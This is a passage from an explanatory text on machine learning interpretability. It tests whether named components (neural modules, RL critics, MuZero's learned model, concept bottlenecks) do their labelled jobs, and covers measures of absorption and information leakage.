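Some labels specify what a part should output. If a module's job is to find the dogs in a photograph, people can draw a box around each dog and compare their boxes with the module's. If a network's job is to predict future reward, researchers can compare its predictions with the rewards that follow. This tests a label more directly than recording when the part is active or removing it to see what changes. But the test only works if the role has a definite correct output, so it would be hard to apply to a component called "planner".

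### Modules that find, filter and count

Neural module networks, which Jacob Andreas and colleagues introduced in 2016, turn a sentence into a small program and run a separate trained module for each step. For "All the dogs are black", the program is

equal(count(find[dogs]), count(filter[black](find[dogs]))).

The `find` module should select every dog, `filter` should keep only the black ones, and `count` should count each set. If a picture shows a black dog and a white dog, the counts should be 2 and 1, so the sentence is false. Although the program reads like an explanation of the answer, designers usually train the modules only on final answers. As with the self-driving car's `red_light`, this training doesn't specify what the intermediate outputs should be.

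Researchers had mostly checked such modules by looking at a few examples. *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues, 2020) measured them systematically on a task where the network is given two photographs and must classify a sentence about them as true or false. The researchers supplied the correct programs, so that no error could come from parsing the sentence incorrectly. An object detector proposed 36 boxes in each image, and each module gave every box a probability. For 536 examples, experts drew the boxes that the modules should have selected.

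A module selects a box if it gives it a probability above 0.5. A selected box is correct if its overlap with one of the experts' boxes is more than half of the area the two cover together. Precision is the share of selected boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of the experts' boxes that the module found. Suppose there are two dogs, and `find` selects a box around one of them, a box around a cat and a box around a bench. Precision is 1/3 and recall is 1/2, which gives an F1 score of 0.4. The final score is the average over all examples.

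| Network | Task accuracy | F1, all modules | F1, `find` only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flexible counter | 71.2% | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Counter that adds up probabilities | 68.4% | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Small counter | 69.6% | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Small counter, isolated words | 67.3% | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| Small counter, pretrained modules | 69.6% | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| Small counter, isolated words, pretrained modules | 68.7% | 0.47 | 0.52 |

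The highest possible F1 was 0.89, because the detector sometimes proposed no suitable box. The underlying vision-and-language network got 71.7% accuracy without any modules. Someone choosing among these module networks by accuracy would pick the one whose modules did their named jobs worst.

### How other parts took over the work

The flexible counter received a description of what each box looked like as well as the probabilities from `find` or `filter`. It could learn to recognise the dogs itself, so training did little to make the earlier modules assign the right probabilities to the boxes. In one case `find` gave meaningless probabilities to most of the boxes, but `count` still produced the correct answer of three. The network's accuracy did not reveal this absorption.

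The simplest counter just adds up the probabilities:

count = Σᵢ *p*ᵢ

A counter that simply adds up the boxes' probabilities has no weights to train and no access to the picture, so its total is right only if the earlier modules supply suitable probabilities. Training lowers those probabilities when the count is too high and raises them when it is too low. But this counter treats two overlapping boxes around one dog as two dogs, and twenty boxes at 5% each as one dog, even if the picture has no dog. A small counter with fewer than 300 weights learns to discount overlapping and doubtful boxes, also without seeing the picture.

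The modules' word inputs caused another problem. Each module receives a list of numbers representing its word, and, like the hidden states that attention weighs, those numbers can contain information about neighbouring words. This leakage can lead to absorption. Given "red car", `find[car]` can learn to select only red cars, which leaves nothing for `filter[red]` to do. In a sentence about llamas eating, `find[llamas]` selected none of the llamas, presumably because none of them was eating. It selected the right boxes in a network where Subramanian and colleagues had blanked out the other words before computing the numbers for "llamas".

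The remaining remedy was to train `find` and `filter` beforehand on another set of pictures, with questions like "Are there any red cars?", and to score the boxes these two parts selected as well as the answers. Combining this with isolated words and the small counter raised F1 from 0.11 to 0.47 but lowered accuracy by 2.5 points.

An F1 of 0.47 is still only about half the maximum, and the size of the improvement depends on the scoring. The score rises from 0.39 to 0.55 if each use of a module counts separately, and from 0.25 to 0.62 if near misses no longer count against precision. Scores also varied widely between modules and between objects. `find` averaged 0.71 on dogs but 0.05 on safety pins, so its name is a much better guide to its output for common objects than for rare ones. The `relocate` module, which should move from an object to a related one, such as from a dog to its tongue,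 scored 0.21 in the improved network and 0.27 in the original.

### Modules that read text

The same team tested networks that answer questions about a passage, such as which touchdown in a match report was the longest. Each module spreads a total probability of 1 over the words of the passage. For 215 questions, people marked the phrases that each module should pick out. If *m*ᵢ is the probability that a module gives to the *i*th correct phrase, its error is

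error = −Σᵢ log *m*ᵢ.

A network trained on answers and some programs had an average module error of 11.2. Adding supervision for the modules that pick out numbers and dates reduced this to 6.5 and slightly raised the score on the task itself, from 65.3 to 65.7. Modules without direct supervision also improved; the error of `find`, for example, fell from 13.7 to 7.6.

These errors are useful for comparing networks on the same questions, but they don't show how close a module is to perfect. When several phrases are correct, they share the probability, so even a perfect module has some error. With four phrases, the lowest possible error is 4 × log 4, or about 5.5.

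The team also tried adding a module that predicts the answer directly from the passage. In networks trained without programs, this raised the task score from 60.8 to 63.5 but also raised the modules' error from 6.9 to 9.5. The extra module made it easy for the network to bypass the more interpretable modules. Whenever it did, those modules got no training, and the shared language network learned to do the reasoning internally.

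The evidence is mixed on whether a network copes better with new combinations of modules when the modules do their named jobs. Subramanian and colleagues tested three of the image networks on longer programs than those in training, on programs with more filters, and on pairs of modules that had never appeared together. The network with the least accurate modules tended to do best. With text, they trained on questions about maximums and "greater than" and tested on minimums and "less than". Supervising the modules raised the score from 32.3 to 78.3. One possible reason for the difference is that the new text questions need a module that reliably picks out the right numbers. The image networks' modules were still often wrong, so a flexible counter that could work around their mistakes may have been more useful.

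### Whether people should decide what is correct

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish a *plausible* explanation, which convinces people, from a *faithful* one, which reflects how the system reached its output. They argue that tests of faithfulness should not use correct answers supplied by people. Such answers reflect what people think the system should do, but we also need to explain its mistakes.

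Module F1 is a flawed measure of faithfulness. Suppose that `find` misses a white dog standing in snow and selects only a black one. The other modules work correctly, so the network counts one dog and one black dog, and wrongly answers that all the dogs are black. The intermediate outputs explain the mistake, but `find` gets a low score. In another network, `find` might select exactly the right boxes while a flexible counter doesn't use them. `find` would then get a perfect score even though the program is a wrong description of how the network reached its answer.

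In ordinary English, the label `find[dogs]` means that the component finds dogs. People who know what a dog is can judge whether the output matches that label, so human annotation is the right standard for this comparison. To check that the rest of the network uses the output as the program specifies, researchers need to intervene, for example by removing one dog from `find`'s output and seeing whether the count falls by one.

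The annotations also have practical limits. People find it hard to draw a box around water or grass. The objects that `relocate` should select were harder to mark because they covered only 7% of the image on average, compared with 19% for `find`. Recall also depends on the 0.5 cut-off. A module that gave every dog 0.4 and everything else 0 would separate them perfectly but have a recall of zero. For some modules, nobody can supply a correct output, as *Multimodal Representations for Teacher-Guided Compositional Visual Reasoning* (2023), which tries to train modules towards expected outputs, acknowledges.

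Jacovi and Goldberg also warn that "inherently interpretable" is only a claim about a design until someone tests it. They want researchers to measure how faithful an explanation is, and for which tasks and inputs, because they expect no method to pass a strict yes-or-no test. A single verdict on `find`, for example, would be misleading because it would hide the gap between dogs and safety pins.

### Value networks and what they are for

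With a value network, the correct output doesn't depend on anyone's judgement, because the job has a mathematical definition. In *reinforcement learning*, a program called an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. Its *policy* gives the probability of each action in each situation, or *state*. The *value* of a state *s* is the total future reward *R* that the agent can expect on average if it continues from *s* with its present policy:

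*V*(*s*) = E[*R* | *s*]

A *value network*, or *critic*, is trained to estimate this number. Many algorithms use it as a *baseline* when they adjust the policy. After the agent takes action *a* in state *s*, training changes the policy's weights in proportion to

∇log π(*a*|*s*) × (*R* − *b*(*s*)).

The first factor is the direction that makes the action more likely, and *b*(*s*) is the baseline. Suppose one action leads to a reward of 100 and another to 102. Without a baseline, training strongly encourages whichever action the agent tries. With a baseline of 101, training discourages the first action and encourages the second.

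The baseline doesn't have to be accurate. Averaged over the actions the policy might take, its contribution to the update is

*b*(*s*) Σₐ π(*a*|*s*) ∇log π(*a*|*s*) = *b*(*s*) ∇Σₐ π(*a*|*s*) = *b*(*s*) ∇1 = 0,

because the probabilities always add up to 1. So any baseline that depends only on the state leaves the average update unchanged. A good one makes individual updates less noisy, and a bad one makes them noisier. In the example, a baseline of 100.5 would be wrong about the value but nearly as useful as 101. This is how a critic can help training without meeting its definition.

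Errors in the critic's predictions matter more when an algorithm also uses those predictions in place of later rewards, which is called *bootstrapping*. The errors then change the average direction of the updates, and collecting more experience does not remove them.

In *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) compared critics' predictions with the true values of states in simulated walking robots. Each critic was trained to match its own previous prediction plus a correction based partly on new rewards. In one task, the critics matched this target closely, even for states they had not trained on, but their predictions were off by about 50% from the rewards the agents went on to collect. A low training loss was therefore poor evidence that the critics estimated value, because the target did not approximate value well.

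They also measured how well the critics worked as baselines by calculating the policy update several times from separate batches of experience and checking how closely the results agreed. With the usual batch of about 2,000 steps, the critic made the updates only slightly more consistent than using no baseline at all. A far more accurate estimate, fitted to five million steps, did much better. Agents trained without any baseline earned just over a tenth as much reward, so an experiment that only removed the critic would have made it look very good at its job. "Learned baseline" would have been a more accurate name than "value function" because it doesn't suggest that the output is a reliable forecast.

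### Critics for language models

Language models are unusually good for testing critics because researchers can restart a model from any point in an answer. When a model working on mathematics problems gets a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, the state is the problem plus the solution so far. The state's value is the probability that the model will reach the correct answer from there.

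Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, estimated this probability by having a model complete each partial solution 256 times. They compared these estimates with the predictions of the critic in Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used training algorithm. For their largest model, the share of predictions within 0.05 of the estimate started low and rose to only 65%. When the critic scored five possible next steps from the same point, it rated the best one highest little more often than chance for most of training. Its errors also grew towards the end of a solution, possibly because later steps differ more from the training data.

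But by the usual measure, the critics looked well trained. *Explained variance* compares the variance that remains after subtracting the critic's predictions with the original variance of the rewards. In the notation of *Le Critique* (2026), it is

1 − Var(*R* − *V̂*) / Var(*R*),

where *V̂* is the critic's prediction. Perfect predictions score 1, and a constant scores 0. The critics in the VinePPO study scored between 0.7 and 0.9.

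A simple case shows how both results can be true. Suppose the model solves half of the problems 95% of the time and the other half 5% of the time. A critic that outputs 0.95 or 0.05 at every step, based only on the kind of problem, reduces the unexplained variance in outcomes from 0.25 to 0.0475, which gives an explained variance of 0.81. But it gives every possible next step in a problem the same score. It predicts how hard the problem is, while its label suggests that it also tracks how well the solution is going.

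Kazemnejad and colleagues then replaced the critic with an average over nine sampled completions and changed nothing else. This raised final accuracy for both models on both datasets. Each round of training took longer, but overall the new method reached PPO's best accuracy 1.5 times faster with the larger model and 3 times faster with the smaller one. This is good evidence that the critic's errors had limited training and that an output closer to the definition would have helped more.

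### Why a critic's predictions become flat

Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, found that critics could distinguish answers that turned out right from ones that turned out wrong, but missed sharp changes within an answer. The true chance of success might jump after one crucial step while the critic's prediction hardly moved. They call this *value flattening*, and they trace part of it to the loss. In their set-up, every one of the *T* positions in an answer has the same training target, the final reward *R*. If *v*ₜ is the prediction at position *t* and *v̄* is the average prediction, then

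(1/*T*) Σₜ (*v*ₜ − *R*)² = (*v̄* − *R*)² + (1/*T*) Σₜ (*v*ₜ − *v̄*)².

The last term penalises any variation within the answer. With unlimited data, the true values would still give a lower average loss than flat predictions, because the same partial solution would sometimes end in success and sometimes in failure. But a critic is usually trained on only one ending for each partial solution. Neighbouring positions also share almost all of their text, so their updates tend to move the critic's weights in the same direction.

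Li and colleagues therefore trained the critic at only a few widely spaced positions, usually 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through an answer. The critic's error in tracking changes within an answer fell by 36%, 11% and 21% at those three points. The average score of a 4-billion-weight model on seven mathematics tests rose from 37.6% to 45.6%. An 8-billion-weight model improved less, from 48.5% to 50.5%.

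Choosing three positions at random gave 36.6% with the smaller model, slightly worse than ordinary PPO. Random positions also remove most of the variation penalty, so the penalty can't be the whole explanation. The result better fits the idea that spacing matters, though fixed positions also guarantee that the critic gets trained near the end of every answer.

Another problem came from treating two different parts as interchangeable. A *reward model* scores a response, and a critic predicts the score that an unfinished response will get. Both take text and output a number, so engineers often used a trained reward model as the critic's starting point. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025) reports that standard PPO with this starting point failed on tasks that need long reasoning. The model's answers became much shorter, and then its performance dropped. The paper attributes the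 failure to biased value estimates, both at the start and during training.

### Training without a critic

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) does not use a critic. The model answers the same question several times, and the average reward of those answers serves as the baseline. Every step of an answer then gets the same credit or blame. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) reports that open-source developers largely abandoned critics after DeepSeek used GRPO to train its R1 reasoning model, citing critics' high memory use and unreliable value estimates, and the simplicity of training without them.

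Their own study of more than 1,200 training runs suggests that critics are still useful when experience is scarce. On mathematics problems, the best version of PPO beat GRPO by 1.9 to 2.7 points with batches of 4 or 16 answers. With batches of 1,024 or more, GRPO tied with or beat every version of PPO. On longer tasks, in which a model runs commands on a computer, PPO led by up to 5.9 points with batches of 128 or 512, and the methods tied at 2,048. PPO with batches of 128 matched GRPO with batches of 512 using about a quarter of the computing time. The longer tasks had only one training run per setting, so the exact margins are uncertain.

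Wei and colleagues explain the pattern by separating noise from bias. Let *c* measure how closely a method's average update points in the ideal direction, with 1 for perfect alignment, and let ν measure how noisy its updates are. With a batch of size *B*, the expected alignment is roughly

*c* / √(1 + ν/*B*).

Suppose a method with a critic has *c* = 0.8 and ν = 100, and one without a critic has *c* = 0.95 and ν = 1,000. With a batch of 16, their alignments are 0.30 and 0.12, so the critic helps a lot. With a batch of 4,096, they are 0.79 and 0.85, because the larger batch averages away most of the noise but not the bias from bootstrapping on the critic's errors. Measurements in a simulated running task mostly fit this account. The methods with a critic always had lower alignment, and they had less noise in 66 of 90 comparisons. When PPO used little bootstrapping, GRPO usually matched it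 but didn't beat it.

Critics in these experiments also received information that the policy did not have, such as the solution to a mathematics problem. Such a critic estimates the chance of success given the solution rather than the value of the state, which can make it a better baseline. In *Le Critique*, critics with extra information explained more of the variance in rewards in every environment tested. The extra information does not bias the baseline as long as it reveals nothing further about which action the policy will choose.

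A useful test of a critic used as a baseline is whether it does better than a constant. *EVPO* (2026) reports that the sign of a critic's explained variance reliably predicts whether it helps or hurts training. A critic with negative explained variance adds more noise than it removes.

Developers are also finding other uses for critics. *S3AC* (2026), which extends training with critics to a model with 397 billion weights, uses the critic to help choose training problems. A critic that mainly recognises hard problems could do this well. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) freezes a trained critic and uses its scores as the reward. With a 4-billion-weight model, this gave higher accuracy on mathematics problems than PPO with correct answers as the reward. The critic therefore contained useful information that ordinary training had not used, even if its step-by-step estimates were poor.

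### MuZero's model of the game

DeepMind's program MuZero plays Go, chess, the Japanese game shogi and Atari video games without being given their rules. It plans by searching through possible moves using what its designers call a "learned model". One network turns the current position into a hidden state, another updates that state for each move the search tries, and a third predicts the best moves and the value of the result. The name "learned model" suggests that the hidden state represents what the board or screen would look like after those moves.

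Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, did not claim this. They wrote that the hidden state has "no semantics of environment state attached". For each imagined step *k*, the training loss adds up three errors:

loss = Σₖ (reward error + value error + policy error), plus a penalty on large weights.

The policy error compares the predicted moves with those MuZero's search preferred. The loss never compares the hidden state with the real next position. Training can therefore produce a hidden state that is useful but can't be used to reconstruct the board.

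A fairer test is whether the model predicts rewards correctly, as a *value-equivalent* model should. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) interprets MuZero's training in these terms. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) applied this test to MuZero agents for two simple control tasks and the Atari game Breakout, comparing the total reward the model predicted for a series of actions with the actual total. The predictions were accurate over one or two steps, but the errors grew with each further step, even when the agent followed its own policy. The errors were larger still for actions the agent was unlikely to take.

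The learned model was less accurate for unfamiliar actions, which limited how much the agent could gain by planning. When He and colleagues let the agent search without the policy's suggestions about which actions to try, searching with the real game worked much better than searching with the learned model, which gave some useful plans in one task and failed completely in the other two. The policy's suggestions normally keep the search among familiar actions, where the model is more accurate. They speculate that the model may mainly help by giving the agent a richer way of computing its policy and values, rather than by letting it discover better plans.

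Their results may not hold for board games. In Go, Schrittwieser and colleagues found that search worked as well with MuZero's learned model as with a perfect one, even when the program had 10 seconds per move, compared with about 0.1 in training. In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) found better hidden states in board games than in Atari games. They report that the model became less accurate over longer simulations, but that planning could correct for the errors. However, they also trained the model to reconstruct the board or screen, so its hidden states may differ from those of the original program.

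Even the name "value-equivalent model" is too strong for the agents He and colleagues tested, because their reward predictions were unreliable beyond a few steps. "Predictor of reward, value and policy for a series of actions" would have been accurate. With that name, an engineer would have no reason to expect the hidden state to provide a picture of the next position, and would know to check the predictions before trusting them on actions the agent rarely takes.

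## Measuring information that a label does not cover

Comparing a component's output with the correct answers can miss leakage, because the information the label doesn't cover may lie in differences too small to make any output wrong. Researchers have studied leakage most closely in *concept bottleneck models*, which are meant to pass every decision through a list of named concepts so that people can check and correct them.

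### How a concept bottleneck works

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues proposed the design in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). An encoder *g* takes an input, such as a photograph of a bird, and gives a score between 0 and 1 to each concept on a fixed list, such as "has wings" or "has a hooked beak". A predictor *f* receives only those scores and names the species. The training data must therefore include the true concepts *c* for each photograph as well as the right answer *y*. In *joint* training, both parts learn together from the loss

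loss = *L*_task(*f*(*g*(*x*)), *y*) + λ *L*_concept(*g*(*x*), *c*).

The first term measures error in the answer, the second measures error in the concepts, and λ sets the weight of the second term. If λ is 0, only the end-task loss remains. In *sequential* training, designers train the encoder on the concepts, freeze it, and then train the predictor on its scores. In *independent* training, they train the predictor on the true concepts, and it receives the encoder's scores only when the network is in use.

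The design's main attraction is that people can correct the concept scores. Koh and colleagues tested it on knee X-rays, using concepts such as bone spurs to predict a grade for the severity of arthritis. If the encoder misses a bone spur, a radiologist can set the bone spur score to 1 and the predictor will calculate a new grade. Koh and colleagues found that such corrections could substantially improve accuracy. But correcting the bone spur score has a predictable effect only if that score contains no information about anything else.

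### Two messages in one score

Suppose a network is trained to distinguish robins from crows, which are equally common in the data, and its only concept is "has wings". Both birds have wings, so the concept's true value doesn't help distinguish them. But the encoder can give robins a score of 0.81 and crows a score of 0.83. A reader will take both scores to mean yes, but the predictor can use the second decimal to tell the birds apart.

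Joint training strongly favours this code. The usual concept loss for a concept that is present is minus the logarithm of its score, so giving robins a score of 0.81 instead of 0.83 raises the average concept loss by only 0.012. Naming the species with certainty, rather than guessing, lowers the task loss by 0.693. The code therefore lowers the total loss unless λ is above about 57. It also makes corrections risky. If the predictor answers "crow" for any score above 0.82, someone who sets a robin's score to 1 to confirm that it has wings will make the predictor misidentify the robin as a crow.

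*Mutual information* measures how much one variable tells us about another:

*I*(*A*;*B*) = *H*(*B*) − *H*(*B*|*A*)

*H*(*B*) is the uncertainty about *B*, measured in bits, and *H*(*B*|*A*) is the uncertainty that remains when we know *A*. With two equally common species *Y*, the uncertainty is 1 bit. The true concept *C* removes none of it, while the encoder's score *Ĉ* removes all of it. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines *task leakage* as a score that tells us more about the answer than the true concept does:

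*I*(*Ĉ*;*Y*) > *I*(*C*;*Y*)

*Inter-concept leakage* means that the score for one concept tells us more about another concept than it should:

*I*(*Ĉ*ᵢ;*C*ⱼ) > *I*(*C*ᵢ;*C*ⱼ)

Both definitions compare the score with the true concept because some overlap is legitimate. For example, webbed feet are evidence that a bird is a duck and that it has a flat bill.

### The first demonstrations

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, trained networks on the knee X-rays, each with only one of the ten concepts. A network that uses its concept as intended should do about as well as a predictor given the concept's true value. They measured the root mean square error in the predicted grade, so lower is better.

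| Concepts available | Joint | Sequential | Independent | True concepts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First concept only | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Seventh only | 0.47 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Tenth only | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| All ten | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.16 |

With joint training, one concept predicted the severity of the arthritis almost as well as ten, and it hardly mattered which one. The score for the tenth concept must have contained much more information about severity than the concept itself does. The other two kinds of training came much closer to the true concept, so Margeloiu and colleagues suggested that independent training might be the only way to get a network that works as intended.

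Margeloiu and colleagues also made heatmaps of the parts of a bird photograph that influenced each concept. The "wing pattern" score depended on the whole bird, and the "leg colour" score did not depend on the leg. One likely reason is that all training photographs of a species had the same concept labels, so an encoder could get the leg colour right by recognising the species. But they warn that heatmap methods may be poorly suited to these networks.

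Training the encoder separately doesn't fully prevent leakage. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, used pictures of handwritten digits and the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so the true answer to both was always no. They trained the encoder first, then trained a predictor to tell whether a digit was odd or even from the encoder's two scores. The predictor was right 69% of the time, whereas the true concept labels would have allowed only 50%.

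The encoder had received no information about odd and even numbers, so the end-task loss could not have caused this. It happened because a score reflects how far a picture lies from the boundary between "4" and "not 4". A 9 usually looks more like a 4 than a 0 does, so the scores help to tell digits apart even among pictures that are clearly not 4s. Mahinpei and colleagues found the same kind of leakage with meaningless concepts defined by random boundaries, and the leakage grew as they added more concepts.

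In another experiment, the right answer was yes if at least two of three unrelated concepts were true, but the network had outputs for only two of them. Predicting the answer from the true values of those two concepts gave an AUC of 0.875, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. The jointly trained network reached 0.999, so its two scores must also have carried information about the third concept. Adding an unlabelled output did not solve the problem, because that output did not reliably capture the missing concept. In a further test, forcing the outputs to be uncorrelated did not solve it either, because uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other.

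### Putting a number on leakage

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, turned the two kinds of leakage into scores. Their concepts-task leakage (CTL) score for concept *i* is

CTLᵢ = max(0, [*I*(*Ĉ*ᵢ;*Y*) − *I*(*C*ᵢ;*Y*)] / *H*(*Y*)).

Dividing by *H*(*Y*) keeps the result between 0 and 1, and the robin and crow example would score 1. The interconcept leakage (ICL) score similarly compares the information shared by two encoder outputs with the information shared by the two true concepts.

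An experiment on pictures of simple 3D shapes shows why accuracy is no substitute for these measurements. It compared two networks that differed only in λ, which was 0.1 in one and 0.01 in the other. Both got every concept and every answer right, but their leakage scores differed. When all the concept scores were replaced with the true values, the network with the larger λ did as well as a predictor trained on true concepts, while the other network's accuracy was 67 percentage points below that predictor's.

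Across eight datasets, the correlation between CTL and the damage done by correcting every concept ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. The range was 0.41 to 0.86 for ICL and −0.06 to 0.82 for an older measure. CTL is therefore a useful warning sign, although on some datasets it leaves much of the damage unexplained. Correcting concepts is itself an imperfect test for leakage. Parisini and colleagues take worse answers after correction as proof of leakage, but a network can improve with corrections and still leak.

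CTL can also miss leakage when an encoder is inaccurate. Imagine four equally common species that are either red or blue and either large or small, with "is red" as the only concept. The true concept provides 1 of the 2 bits needed to name the species. An encoder output that indicated size instead of colour would also provide 1 bit, so CTL would be zero even though everything in the output was leaked. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) uses a measure that avoids this problem, by asking what the score adds for someone who already knows the true concept:

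*I*(*Y*;*Ĉ*|*C*) = *H*(*Y*|*C*) − *H*(*Y*|*Ĉ*,*C*)

In this example it equals 1 bit. Poor concept accuracy would reveal a case this extreme, but a slightly inaccurate encoder could hide a smaller leak in the same way.

Parisini and colleagues also looked for the causes of leakage. One cause is giving the concepts too little weight in the loss. Raising this weight, λ, reduced leakage only to a minimum above zero, and very high values made training worse. Another cause is a predictor that is too simple for the task. If the right answer is yes when exactly one of two concepts is true, a predictor that can only add up weighted scores can't compute it from the true concept values, so joint training will push the encoder to do it instead, which is absorption as well as leakage.

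Missing concepts are another cause. In a medical example from Parisini and colleagues, a network recommends cancer treatment from biopsies, using concepts such as how aggressive the tumour looks. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, but the network has no concept for this. Training may lead the encoder to put information about the spread into the aggressiveness score. A doctor who corrects that score would then unknowingly also change what the predictor receives about the spread.

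### Adding a real bottleneck

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) argues that leakage is unsurprising given the standard loss. The concept term rewards each score for containing its concept, but no term penalises it for containing anything else, so a score could in principle encode the entire photograph and still satisfy the loss.

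Their remedy is to add a penalty for information that the true concept does not explain. Let *z*ⱼ be the encoder's output for concept *j* before the network squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1. For a yes-or-no concept, the penalty is essentially

γ Σⱼ (*z*ⱼ − *t*ⱼ)²,

where *t*ⱼ is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. Robins and crows both have wings, so the penalty pushes both towards 3. Almudévar and colleagues also add random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each *z*ⱼ. Scores of 0.81 and 0.83 correspond to values of *z* that differ by only 0.14, so the noise would drown most of the difference.

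In one test, networks had to name the shape of an object in a computer-drawn room, and the concepts were the object's colour and size. Leakage was measured as the share of the uncertainty about the floor and wall colours that the encoder's outputs removed, beyond what the true concepts explained.

| Network | Uncertainty about floor and wall removed | Accuracy on shape |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No concepts | 45.5% | 100.0% |
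| Joint concept bottleneck | 18.1% | 100.0% |
| Weak penalty | 2.5% | 100.0% |
| Medium penalty | 0.2% | 32.2% |
| Strong penalty | 0.0% | 30.1% |
| Concepts rounded to 0 or 1 | 18.4% | 29.7% |

The last three rows suggest that an object's colour and size alone allow only about 30% accuracy, so most of the standard concept bottleneck's success came from leakage. The weak penalty seems to have nearly eliminated leakage, yet that network still named every shape. The predictor must have been receiving information about shape that a test for floor and wall colours could not detect.

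This was a harsh test because the concepts had little to do with the answer. Even the strong penalty lowered accuracy on bird photographs only from 77.6% to 73.5%. Correcting many concepts could increase the errors of standard concept bottlenecks. Networks with a weak or medium penalty generally benefited most from corrections.

### Rounding the concepts and adding side channels

A simpler remedy is to round each score to 0 or 1 before the predictor receives it, which makes the concepts *hard* rather than *soft*. Scores of 0.81 and 0.83 then both become 1. The encoder's outputs may still contain extra information, as the last row of the table shows, but the predictor can't use it. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) reports a direct test with concepts that were deliberately uninformative about the answer. Soft scores still gave high accuracy, but rounding them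 lowered it to about 50%, the level expected from uninformative concepts.

Parisini and colleagues treat a network with hard concepts and independent training as free of leakage by definition. Hard concepts alone don't always prevent leakage, because a pattern of ones and zeros can work as a code. Eight outputs have 256 possible patterns, enough to give each of 200 bird species its own if training is free to choose what the outputs mean. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of random hard concepts captured a surprising amount of information about the digits. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) likewise warns that irrelevant hard concepts can carry unintended information to the predictor.

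Rounding also tends to reduce accuracy. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) describes two additions that Marton Havasi and colleagues made in response in 2022. The first was to predict the concepts in sequence, so that each prediction could use the earlier ones. The second was a *side channel*, a separate unlabelled output that carries other information useful for the prediction. This keeps the extra information out of the named scores, but it also allows the predictor to bypass them. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* reports that side channels improve accuracy but make the network harder to interpret and correct.

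### A low leakage score without a working bottleneck

In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) built a test in which they knew the true rule. Networks had to sort drawings of robots into two fictional types, Glorps and Drents, using features such as head and foot shape. The researchers used Parisini and colleagues' scores to measure leakage in four designs, each trained once.

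| Design | CTL | ICL |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard concept bottleneck | 0.0523 | 0.0124 |
| Concept embedding model | 0.0982 | 0.0240 |
| Probabilistic concept bottleneck | 0.1084 | 0.0414 |
| Energy-based concept bottleneck | 0.0017 | 0.0000 |

The energy-based design had by far the best leakage score, near zero, because it predicted the type of robot directly from the picture. Its answer didn't depend on its concept scores, so they held little extra information. Someone who chose a network by its leakage score would have picked the one whose concepts explained its answers least.

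When a person corrects a concept, this design switches to predicting from the concepts. In a version where an image-and-text model had supplied the concept labels, correcting at most one concept per robot reduced accuracy from 83.8% to 66.2%. Almudévar and colleagues also tested an energy-based network on the shape task. They detected the bypass by looking beyond the named scores to the information in the network's internal representation, which retained slightly more about the floor and wall than a network with no concepts did.

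A probe's high accuracy can also mislead because, as with brain decoding, the information it finds may be mostly unused. Concept embedding models represent each concept by a list of numbers, which can carry more information than a single score. Skirzyński and colleagues gave one of these models robots with foot shapes that were absent from its training data. A probe could tell from the embeddings whether the feet were pointed with 99% accuracy, but the model's predictor made little use of this information.

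To find out what a network relies on, they "corrected" its concepts with its own answers. If the score for a concept was 0.81, they replaced it with 1. This leaves every yes or no unchanged, so any drop in accuracy must come from losing information beyond the yes or no. For the standard design, they report the change in accuracy on the robots whose concepts they replaced:

| Source of the concepts | Replaced with its own rounded answers | Replaced with the true answers |
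| --- | --- | --- |
| The true rule | 0.0 points | +25.4 points |
| A person's list, with gaps | 0.0 points | +27.7 points |
| The same list, labelled by a model | −11.3 points | −14.7 points |
| A list written by a language model | −7.8 points | −7.8 points |

Corrections worked with the first two lists because they supplied the truth. With the two automated lists, the true answers did no better than the network's own answers, so the loss of leaked information can account for most of the damage. This control directly tests whether the predictor depends on the part of a score that people disregard, and it doesn't require estimating mutual information.

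### When leakage is useful

Espinosa Zarlenga objects to treating all leakage as a fault. Lists of concepts are almost always incomplete, because labels are expensive and nobody can think of everything that matters in advance. A network that uses only the listed concepts will therefore be inaccurate, however well it uses them.

One experiment compared two networks on bird photographs with only 22 concepts. The network with independent training and no side channel named the species correctly 47.6% of the time, compared with 73.3% for the network with a side channel of 500 unlabelled outputs. Both recognised the concepts about equally well, and the network with the side channel also benefited from corrections.

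It benefited because its training included an extra term, the task loss after every concept has been set to its true value:

*L*_int = *L*_task(*f*(*c*, *r*), *y*)

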